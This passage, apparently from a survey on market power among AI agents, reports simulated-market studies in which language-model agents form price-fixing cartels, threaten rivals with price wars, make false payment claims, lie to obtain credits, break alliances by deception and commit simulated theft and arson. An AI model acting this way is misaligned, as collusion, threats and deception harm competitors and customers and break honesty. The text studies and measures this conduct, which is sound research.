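Suppose agent A has found a supplier that charges $1.20 a bottle, while agent B pays $1.50. A offers to sell B bottles at $1.35 if B charges customers at least $2.50. B saves 15 cents on each bottle but can no longer undercut A. If B cuts its price anyway, A can stop supplying it. B then has to return to the more expensive supplier, and its vending machine may be empty until a delivery arrives. A profits from B's sales as well as its own, and it sets a minimum price for both machines.

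B could refuse, and it would lose little while other wholesalers were available. Its position gets worse if it stops looking for other wholesalers or lets its stock run down because A has been reliable. Its sales might not fall in the meantime, so the harm would appear as lower attainable value rather than lost market share.

Threats can keep a cartel together or punish a rival outside it. Opus 4.8 frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices. In one email, it told a competitor that it and another cartel member had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would run out of money first. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 expressed concern about severe price wars, though its rival never started one. In the Arena, agents can threaten each other in writing and state their terms.

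The Arena's rules make it hard to carry out such a threat fully. The daily fee is only $2, so an agent that kept its first $500 and never sold anything could pay for 250 days, and Andon Labs would end its run more than ten days after that. A price war could ruin a rival that had spent its cash on unsellable stock sooner, but driving it out would still take much longer than the ten days in the lobby example.

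After GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price floor and Opus 5 cut its prices too, Sol asked management to penalise Opus 5. This achieved nothing because management did not act on complaints. If management had trusted whoever complained first, Sol could have removed a competitor just by sending the same message.

### Whether any agent had a monopoly

Judging by the final balances, no agent appears to have taken over the market. In September, the three agents held 39.7, 30.5 and 29.9 percent of their combined money. Treating these as market shares gives a concentration index of about 3,390, compared with 3,333 for three equal sellers. TechFeed's rounded July balances give about 3,680, mainly because Kimi K3 fell behind. Both indexes are far below the 6,600 in the lobby example.

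These balances are only a rough guide to sales. An agent could make half of all sales at a thin margin and finish with less money than a rival that sold half as much. Supplier prices, refunds and payments between agents also change the balance, which started at $500 for every agent.

Averaging over games can also hide dominance. If each of three agents took the whole market in one game and nothing in the other two, their average balances would be equal and the index would be 3,333. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games, so the averages combine games with different winners. Sales records for each game and product would give a much better measure and show whether the agents had divided the products among themselves.

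Similar balances don't rule out a cartel of equals either. Detecting one would require a Nash price for the Arena, but Andon Labs' posts compare balances instead. The solo score also can't serve as the monopoly benchmark, because three machines in the Arena seem to reach more demand than one machine does in the solo test. The three September agents finished with a combined $26,554, nearly twice what GPT-6 Sol made alone.

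The agents that used their supplies to dictate a rival's prices came closest to monopoly power in the legal sense. But even Kimi K3, which both rivals undercut, was not shut out and ended with more than six times its starting money. Some games had cartels, and in some, agents tried to control a rival, but the balances show no sign of a lasting monopoly.

Competition also seems to have cost most agents money. Li and colleagues compared the profits of 12 models when they ran alone and when they had rivals in the Arena. The average was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. Nine of the 12 earned less with rivals, despite any gains from colluding.

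### How common the conduct was

Li and colleagues' count of misaligned emails is a useful check, because selected quotations can make rare behaviour look normal. They collected all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in the 20 games, which involved 13 models. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each email without seeing which model had written it. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, even if nobody acted on it. A separate program checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

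By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, with at least one in every game. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. Collusion therefore appeared in fewer than 3 percent of all emails, but it still matters because a single email can start a cartel that lasts for months.

The result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. Models from Google and OpenAI repeated the whole classification and found rates of 11.5 and 10.4 percent. All the judges may have missed cases. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand and found seven misaligned, but the first stage of the main classification caught only four of those.

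OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was among the models whose misaligned emails were largely explicit proposals to collude, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so collusion was not limited to Claude models. Differences between versions from the same company were more than four times as large as differences between companies. How much money a model made on its own did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails or whether it directed them at weaker rivals.

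An agent's situation was more informative. If a rival had sent it a misaligned email among their last five, the odds that its next email to that rival would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. A 12.6 percent chance, for example, would become about 19 percent. The odds were also 1.58 times as high when the agent was low on stock, although this link was weaker when the other two judges classified the emails. These correlations do not prove that one misaligned email causes another, but they suggest that a model's record in the Arena depends partly on its rivals.

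Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the same simulation with Harper Jung, thinks the agents acted deliberately. In an article published by Harvard (2026), he says that the refusal of refunds and the decisions to collude were "not an accident" and served to maximise profit. Li and colleagues found some support for this in the case of collusion. They had the agents' reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails. In 33 of these, the intent was explicit in the reasoning, and most of the 33 emails proposed collusion.

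By contrast, the main judge did not confirm intent behind any of the 131 false claims for which reasoning was available. Many were about payments that the agent could have checked in its own bank records, which it had often looked at within the past day. The agents may have been careless or confused, but Li and colleagues could read only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out an intent to deceive. Andon Labs tries to exclude honest mistakes from its own reports by calling a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

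### Objections to the evidence

Each round consists of only a few games, but it is still hard to explain by chance why Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a split this extreme would occur about once in 210 times. Their opponents may also have made a difference, since Opus 5 faced an agent that was itself proposing price floors, while Opus 5.5 faced two that never colluded. Opus 5.5's roughly thirty recorded refusals suggest that the model had changed too. Running Opus 5.5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 would separate the effect of the model from that of its opponents.

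The prompt rewards only money, whereas a real firm would probably give its agent some rules, which is a fair reason not to treat the Arena as a forecast of how businesses will behave. But the prompt doesn't explain why some models collude and others refuse, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 pursued the same goal and rejected cartels. The objective makes collusion attractive, but a model's training seems to affect whether it colludes.

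*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* discusses the criticism that experiments on collusion are too stylised to predict what happens in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. This criticism applies less to the Arena than to a game in which sellers only set prices, because the Arena's agents also have to find suppliers and cope with late deliveries. But the Arena still has only three or four sellers, and they can easily email one another. The agents also made explicit agreements, so they can't be defended on the grounds that tacit collusion is legal for people.

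Most of the evidence also comes through one company, Andon Labs, which designs and runs the simulation, chooses which passages to publish, and sells evaluations to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm them. Soltes and Jung at Harvard and Li and colleagues at MIT read the records themselves, but they worked from the same collection of games, and Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is one of Li's co-authors. Outsiders cannot simply rerun the Arena because Andon Labs does not distribute it publicly.

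TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own tests found less deception in Opus 5 than in the company's other recent models. This result and the Arena's can both be right, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios, whereas the Arena combines a profit goal, competitors and weak supervision over a simulated year.

The hardest objection to settle is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes nobody can be hurt may treat price-fixing as a move in a game. Andon Labs accepts that this belief helps models justify what they do.

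Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that this would be reassuring only if models could reliably tell a simulation from real work. People can separate a video game from their own lives, but nobody has shown that AI models can do the same. A model that mistook a real shop for a test could engage in real price-fixing.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also improve a model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because the designers might have programmed a punishment for it. The Arena could therefore make a model look worse or better than it would be in a real business. Andon Labs also has models running real vending machines, a shop and a café, so it could compare how the same model treats suppliers and refund requests in both settings. Testing for cartels this way would be harder, because a real shop's competitors are mostly people who have not agreed to take part.

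## How agents claim territory and form alliances

An agent can control a resource such as an orchard by keeping other agents away from it. Unlike a seller, which can lose customers to a cheaper competitor, the agent doesn't need to offer anyone a better deal. Researchers have studied this kind of control mostly with learning agents that gather apples on a small map and can temporarily remove each other from the game. Language-model agents have since faced similar choices in board games and simulated towns, where they can also make promises.

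### When keeping others out is worth the cost

An agent can't gather apples while it is chasing rivals off a patch. Suppose agents A and B can each pick up to 12 apples a day. If the patch grows 12 apples a day and they share it equally, each gets 6. If A keeps B out, and doing so takes as long as picking 2 apples, A gets 10. But if the patch grows 100 apples a day, both agents can pick 12, so guarding would leave A with 10 apples instead of 12.

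Regrowth matters because excluding a rival, like the price war in the lobby, brings a loss first and a gain later. If A spends a week driving B off and picks nothing, it gives up 42 apples. At 4 extra apples a day, A then needs 11 days of guarding to recover them, which it can't do if the patch yields only one crop.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested how scarcity affects fighting. In its game Gathering, two learning agents collect apples worth one point each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Hits earn no points, but two of them remove the rival for a set time. The researchers varied the apple delay and the removal time, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each version.

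The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. The differences usually appeared early in training and persisted. The comparison is similar to the earlier suggestion of rerunning an experiment with a second storeroom. The same learning program became far less aggressive when there was enough for both agents, so the set-up caused much of the conflict.

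The agents' design also affected how much they fought. Those that put more weight on future rewards fought more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later, but even they didn't learn to fight when apples were very plentiful. Agents with larger neural networks also fought more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, larger networks made the agents cooperate more. More capable agents may therefore be better at whichever behaviour takes more skill, which isn't always aggression.

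Leibo and colleagues also matched agents from the aggressive conditions against agents from the peaceful ones. Where the payoffs formed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but both did better if both were peaceful than if both were aggressive. A peaceful agent with an aggressive rival was repeatedly removed from the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had at least some time to collect apples alone.

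### Twelve agents and an orchard they can ruin

In Gathering, apples return on schedule however many the agents take. On the map that Perolat and colleagues built, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
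| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never regrows |

An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples unpicked for more to grow. With twelve agents on a larger map, an agent didn't benefit from holding back, because another could take any apple it left. The agents learned to strip the map, and at their worst they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

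After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, because the agents had learned to use their beam to remove one another from play. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, and the attacker lost only the time it took to chase and aim. Some agents were always out of play, so fewer were harvesting and the apples had time to grow back, although no agent had learned to conserve the orchard for the group. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its early level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner in each game.

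The agents still fought more than was best for the group. After 3,000 games, Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. An agent that used it always earned more than one that didn't, so in equilibrium everyone used it. But average earnings were highest when seven agents didn't use it.

This fighting didn't establish territory, because a removed agent came back after 25 steps and could go anywhere. To see whether an agent would hold a particular area, the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map, kept the others out and left enough apples there to regrow. It collected more than the other eleven, which exhausted most of the remaining map. The researchers had given it the ability to exclude others but hadn't told it to claim land.

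In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and compared a map without walls to maps where walls enclosed several regions, each with either one entrance or three. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could block it. The first agent to learn this took most of the apples for a long time.

Whether the early leader stayed ahead depended on the land. When the regions were equally productive, other agents eventually learned the same strategy and caught up. When one region had denser apples, which grew back faster as a result, the early leader kept its lead. On the maps with more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn the strategy gained no advantage. The map reset after every game, so the leader carried forward only what it had learned, not customers or wealth.

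These agents also trained and played with the same rivals, so a guard might have learned to exclude only opponents it knew. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) addresses this by separating the map and its physics, called the substrate, from the agents. Researchers may train their agents on a substrate, but the tests put them among unfamiliar agents. In the suite's territory games, agents claim blocks of wall, which then give their owner small rewards at random. Agents can also destroy blocks or permanently remove a rival, which frees everything that rival had claimed. A successful attack in these games is worth far more than 25 steps without competition.

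### Why two weaker agents join against a third

One agent can rarely hold off everybody else, but two may be able to. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 45, 30 and 25. Any two can drive out the third, and the winners divide 100 apples in proportion to their strength:

| Alliance | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A and C | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| B and C | 0 | 55 | 45 |

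B and C each do best with the other, because any agent that joins A, the strongest, has to give it the larger share. B and C therefore join forces, and A gets nothing.

The same reasoning limits the size of the winning side. If all three agents shared the apples equally, each would get 33, but two that could win without the third would get 50 each. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that coalitions competing for a fixed prize will therefore tend to be just large enough to win. He expected larger coalitions when members are unsure how strong the other side is, because an extra ally helps protect them if they have underestimated it.

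If the agents can bargain over the shares, no alliance is safe. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 apples each. C, who would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40. A then offers C 50, B responds by offering A 60, and so on. A division is safe from such offers only if every pair of agents gets at least 100 apples between them, because any pair with less could do better by leaving. The three pairs would then total at least 300. That total counts each agent twice, so the division would need at least 150 apples, and there are only 100.

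An alliance that keeps changing members excludes someone every day but may not exclude the same agent for long. To hold territory jointly, the partners need a way to make their agreement last.

### Promises without enforcement

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied why alliances fail. In what they call an alliance dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other or afraid of being betrayed. They generated 1,000 random games with three players, two actions and a fixed total payoff. In 54 percent of them, one player could put the other two in this position by sticking to a fixed way of playing.

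In one of their examples, each player chooses heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from both of the others' gets nothing, and the other two split the prize. If all three choose the same side, they share it equally. Suppose C always plays heads. A and B could take half each by both playing tails, but the risk is one-sided:

| A's choice | If B plays tails | If B plays heads |
|---|---|---|
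| Tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Neither A nor B ever does worse by playing heads. Unless they started out cooperating perfectly, the learning agents settled on heads and got a third each.

Hughes and colleagues then built a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips in their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give a chip of its own colour to another player or throw one away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie for first share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can therefore take half the prize each, but one of them has to give first, and the other may not give anything back. Three learning agents soon stopped giving chips, so each game ended in a three-way tie.

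When the researchers replaced one of the three learners with a program that copied whatever another learner did, that learner began to give the program chips, and the two shared the prize. A learner could adapt to a partner that was already reliable, but three learners starting from scratch didn't become reliable partners for each other.

The researchers then allowed contracts. On every turn, an agent could name a partner and propose an action for each of them. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently shut out the third. When all three could sign, they threw away fewer chips, but their rewards swung up and down during training as they competed for the two places in the alliance, as one would expect from the division of 100 apples.

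In a milder version, agents that failed to keep a promise within six steps lost one point, which was as much as the whole prize. At first, the agents acted at random, so they broke their contracts, lost points and learned never to sign. Hughes and colleagues solved this by making the agents sign some contracts during training until they had learned to keep them. The agents then also formed alliances, though they gave away fewer chips than when the game enforced every deal.

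Enforcement helped the allies and hurt the third agent. When a three-way tie became a two-way tie, each ally gained a sixth of the prize and the excluded agent lost its third. Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic activity, but warn that the game is only a toy. In an economy where trade creates something new, contracts could leave everyone better off. But a cartel could also use them to hold its members to agreed prices. Without such contracts in Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol was free to undercut the price floor it had proposed.

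### Alliances made by talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate privately with one another, then write secret orders that all take effect at once. The rules don't require players to keep their promises. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which is hard to do without help.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. One part of the program predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero could form alliances without contracts partly because it had learned from records of human games, whereas the agents in Gifting had no experience of keeping or breaking a promise.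 Meta tried to make Cicero honest, but critics later pointed to games in which it promised to support a player and then helped attack that player.

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without being trained for it. The media company Every had several play against one another in 2025. In one game, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by promising a four-way draw that the rules didn't allow. After that, o3 eliminated Opus 4 and won. The alliance stopped one leader but helped another take over, though a single game between older models doesn't show how often this happens.

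### When one state absorbs the rest

Political scientists were simulating territorial conquest long before language models existed. Bremer and Mihalka in 1977, and Cusack and Stoll in 1990, filled a map of hexagons with states that judged their neighbours' strength, looked for allies, went to war and took land when they won. Some runs ended with a single empire, while in others several states survived.

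Whether one state comes to dominate can depend on how early the others unite against it. Suppose five states have strengths of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, and a state that conquers another adds the loser's strength to its own. At the start, the other four could easily stop the strongest, with 70 against 30. If they let it take the two weakest states, it has 55 and the remaining two have only 45 between them, so they can no longer stop it even by allying. Yet before that point, each state would rather let the others do the fighting.

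Losses in war can also prevent an empire from forming. If the strongest state loses 12 in strength while conquering a state that adds only 10, it ends up weaker, and its neighbours don't have to cooperate to contain it.

In Robert Axelrod's tribute model, from the 1990s, ten actors sit in a circle and can demand payment from a neighbour, but can't annex it. The neighbour must then pay or fight. An actor that pays becomes more committed to the one it paid, and this commitment leads them to fight on the same side later. The actors started with no ties to each other, but these payments produced blocs of allies. Histories differed greatly between runs under the same rules, and fighting on behalf of allies could bring down even the strongest actor.

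### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI gave language-model agents many more ways to deal with scarcity. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five identical simulated towns for 15 days. In four towns, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. Each agent began with three credits and had to spend credits to restore its energy. It died if its energy ran out. Agents earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also give credits to each other or steal them.

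Proposals at the town hall could change the rules, redistribute credits or remove an agent, and needed support from 70 percent of the agents. Theft, violence and arson were against the rules but possible. The table combines the results from Akkil and colleagues with crime totals for the four single-model towns from Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of votes in favour |
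|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | High, on a few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, ended after seven days | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Close to 55% |

These results come from the company that built the simulation, which also sells systems for running AI agents. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, but they chose one representative run of each to publish. They used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and they don't claim to rank the models. In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, the company's chief executive cites the results as a reason to add a separate safety layer based on formal verification.

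The prompts encouraged some of the conflict. Agents read in them that they could regain "influence" by punching or intimidating others, but also that physical violence was a crime. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's was to use its resources to win loyalty or destabilise rivals. But every town had the same roles and rules, so these instructions can't explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed hundreds.

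The crimes did not gain agents any territory either. Of the 683 crimes in Gemini's town, Verdict counts 507 as physical conflicts and 111 as arson. Many tools worked only in particular places, so an agent could deny them to others by setting fire to a building such as the library. But the fire closed the building to everyone for four hours, including the arsonist.

According to Angelo, GPT-5-mini's agents did not prioritise their own survival. They failed to secure energy, a clear instrumental goal, even though the prompt warned them that they would die without it. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a language-model agent will pursue resources just because it needs them.

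Claude's town may have been less unanimous than its 98 percent approval rate suggests. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six other agents voted for it. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of fewer than six per proposal. Up to three agents may not have voted before a typical proposal passed, and the 98 percent doesn't include their views. Seven agents could in principle have used the town hall to take credits from the other three. One of the first laws did move credits away from inactive agents, but all ten agents survived.

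Claude's agents also lied to get credits. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the record of agents' balances and confirmed 18 in which an agent asked for help, claiming it had nothing left when it still had credits. That was the highest number in any town, but agents often sent the same false claim to several other agents, so there were fewer separate lies than messages.

Most offers to buy support failed, as the experiments with Gifting would suggest. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote and five offers to pay an agent to harm or pressure someone else. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In the other cases they checked, the payment never arrived, the agent voted the other way or the money was returned. Nothing forced the agents to keep private deals, even though they had a town hall.

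Agents in the mixed town behaved differently from those running the same model elsewhere. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed no crimes in the Claude town, but in the mixed town it threatened and twice robbed a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. That is plausible, but Grok's agents all died within days in their own town, so the comparison is also between a short emergency and a much longer run.

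The mixed town may have come closest to having one dominant agent. Akkil and colleagues report a Gini coefficient for credits of 0.59 there, compared with 0.51 in Gemini's town and 0.48 in Claude's, and they treat values above 0.60 as a sign of substantial concentration. But they count only surviving agents, and with three survivors the standard formula can't give more than 0.67. If they used that formula, one agent held about nine-tenths of the credits. It may not have held them for long, since credits changed hands fastest in this town.

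*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a September 2026 follow-up in which Emergence ran seven worlds for 16 days and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The vote permanently removed that agent, which no guard in the apple games could do, but Barkley doesn't indicate that the voters wanted its credits.

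## What makes an early winner hard to displace

Suppose A has driven B and C out of the lobby and now charges $3 for a bottle of water. B then returns and sells the same water for $2.80. A worker who buys 20 bottles a month would save $4 by switching to B, but would have to set up a new payment account and give up the credit left in their account with A. If the worker puts the trouble and the lost credit at $6, staying with A is cheaper for that month.

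Economists call the $6 a switching cost. A customer moves to a better seller only if

n × g > S,

where g is the gain on each purchase, n is the number of purchases the customer considers, and S is the cost of moving. At $2.80 the total gain is $4, so B fails to win the customer although its offer is better. At $2.50 the gain is $10, and the customer moves.

In this example, the switching cost protects A by only 30 cents a bottle. Water costs each seller $1, so B could profitably win the worker over whenever A charges more than $1.30. A can keep charging $3 only if B stays away or can't afford stock. The protection shrinks to 2.5 cents a bottle if the worker thinks a year ahead and spreads the switching cost over 240 bottles, and B could remove it by giving new customers $6 of credit. Sellers can face switching costs too, for example when they depend on a competitor for wholesale stock.

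An early winner may keep its customers without lock-in, because its water is colder or its machine never runs out. Those customers lose nothing by staying. One way to test for lock-in is to erase the history and let everyone choose again. If the same agent wins again, its lead probably comes from good performance. If the customers now split evenly, something about the past was keeping them with the early winner.

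### Buyers that share a bias

Researchers have found that language models often favour a seller for reasons unrelated to price or quality. A rival has to overcome that preference just as it would a switching cost, so it can lock in AI buyers even though they can compare sellers and fill in a payment form within seconds.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, and features such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged some of them and paid for one of the offers it received. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

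Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference.

Taking the first offer hurts a customer only if a later one is better. This habit may help explain why customers did worse when their agents saw more search results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list can lead an agent to contact less suitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

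The fastest seller isn't necessarily the one that has sold the most. Nobody in this market learned from earlier sales, so the experiment doesn't show a winner keeping its position. A large seller could keep its lead by paying for faster replies than its rivals can afford, but a small seller with a fast server could also take the market from it.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. They asked each AI model to buy a good one for a typical person, and shuffled the positions between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the stapler brands never sold.

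The researchers also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges at random, which let them express each advantage as a price difference. For Claude, having twice as many reviews offset a 19 percent higher price. An "Overall Pick" badge offset a 92 percent higher price, and a place in the top row offset a 113 percent higher price.

Suppose A and B sell equally good staplers that cost $5 to make, and A charges $15. A has 800 reviews and B has 100, a lead of three doublings. By Claude's estimates, this lead offsets a price 1.194³, or 1.70, times as high, so B has to charge less than about $8.80 to become the more likely choice. If A also has the badge, B has to charge less than about $4.60, which is below its cost. These figures are rough because such large price gaps were rare in the experiment, but they show how a preference can shut out an equally efficient rival.

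Some of A's advantage may be deserved, since reviews carry information about quality. The researchers assigned the badge at random in this experiment, so it carried no such information. If a real platform gives its badge to the best-selling products, the badge will make those products sell even more.

### One model, many customers

A bias matters more when many buyers share it. Suppose 300 people choose between two similar sellers, and each is 55 percent likely to prefer A. If they choose independently, A gets about 165 customers and B about 135. If all 300 instead give the same instructions to one model that has a slight but consistent preference for A, A gets all 300. The concentration index is about 5,050 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

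*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that shared shopping agents reliably make the same biased choice from the same input across millions of purchases. Allouah and colleagues' results suggest a weaker effect. Even when offered the same set of products, Claude chose the Fitbit less than half the time. Demand also spreads out when buyers use different models. If a third of buyers used each of the three models, the Fitbit's share would be about 32 percent.

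Different models may still make more similar choices than different people do. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that leading models learn from much of the same text and have similar designs. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when they were rewarded for choosing differently, while people's choices diverged. If AI buyers behave this way, they may keep choosing a popular seller even when some of them would do better elsewhere.

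Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. Their caution is useful for simulated economies too. Independent buyers can all reject the same bad seller, so a brand with no sales isn't proof that the buyers share a bias.

A lead that depends on a model's preferences can disappear when the model changes. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, so they repeated the test with the same products. The bestselling office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one Fitbit's share fell by 25 percentage points, though the sellers had done nothing different. But the market may be just as concentrated after the update, even with new leaders in some categories.

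A rival can also adapt its product description to the model that is shopping. When Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description, the product gained between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on the shopping model. Only a quarter of the rewrites made a statistically significant difference, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. An established seller can do the same, so rewriting helps a newcomer only if the newcomer adapts faster.

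Telling a model to ignore position did little to remove its preference for the top row. Other changes seem to work better. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected AI shoppers' final choices mainly when the models used less reasoning. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller's agent to negotiate with several buyers. Before training, the agent pursued whichever buyer opened with the highest bid, even if that bid was only a few cents higher. After training, it tested all the buyers before settling on one. In one example, the trained agent captured 84.7 percent of the available gain, compared with 1.5 percent for the untrained agent.

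The rules of the market also matter. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same models the same goods to trade under five sets of rules. The models achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains when a central system collected all the bids before matching them, but only 56.4 percent when they bargained in random pairs. A preference for the first offer would have no effect in the centrally matched market, because buyers don't receive offers one at a time.

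### Conventions that nobody leaves alone

A convention can last even if every participant is free to drop it. Suppose all agents trade on A's marketplace, where a completed trade is worth $100 to each side. B opens a marketplace where the same trade is worth $120, but an agent that goes there alone finds nobody to trade with. If a fraction q of the other agents have already moved and partners meet at random, moving pays only if

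120q > 100(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 45 percent. B's marketplace is 20 percent better, yet nearly half the agents have to move before it makes sense for the next one to follow. The cost of leaving comes from the other users, as it does in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested how such conventions form among language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, here a letter, from a list in every interaction. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't tell it that it belongs to a larger group.

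Populations of 24 agents settled on a single letter as a shared name. Three of the four models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once the agents had agreed on a letter, they kept using it, even though it was no more useful than the others.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. In one test, with no memory of earlier interactions, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3 percent of the time.

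The bias toward M came from how the agents responded to failure. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 percent of cases. Agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. Agents then met M more often in successful interactions, which reinforced it. Testing a single agent with no memory wouldn't reveal this collective bias. In a market, such a bias could help decide which of two equally good marketplaces the agents adopt.

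To test what would overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the alternative name. A minority can succeed because the other agents remember only recent interactions. Suppose ordinary agents use whichever name they heard more often in their last five interactions, and a quarter of a large population always uses the alternative. By chance, about 10 percent of the ordinary agents hear the alternative at least three times and switch. Its use rises to 33 percent, so 20 percent of the ordinary agents then hear it at least three times, and the change spreads until everyone has switched. If only 10 percent of the population is committed, use of the alternative levels off at about 11 percent.

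The language models varied much more than this simple rule suggests. In one Llama 3 population, one committed agent in 48, or 2 percent, was enough to overturn the convention. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger of the two conventions took a committed group of 67 percent. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents at all. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

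These thresholds depend partly on the time allowed, since most populations had only 30 rounds to change. The models are old, and all the agents in a population used the same one. The two names were equally good, so the results show that a convention can last without being better than its rival, but they don't show how much better a rival would have to be to replace it. The marketplace example suggests that a better alternative should need fewer committed users, though each model could have its own threshold.

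### Collusion that outlives its reward

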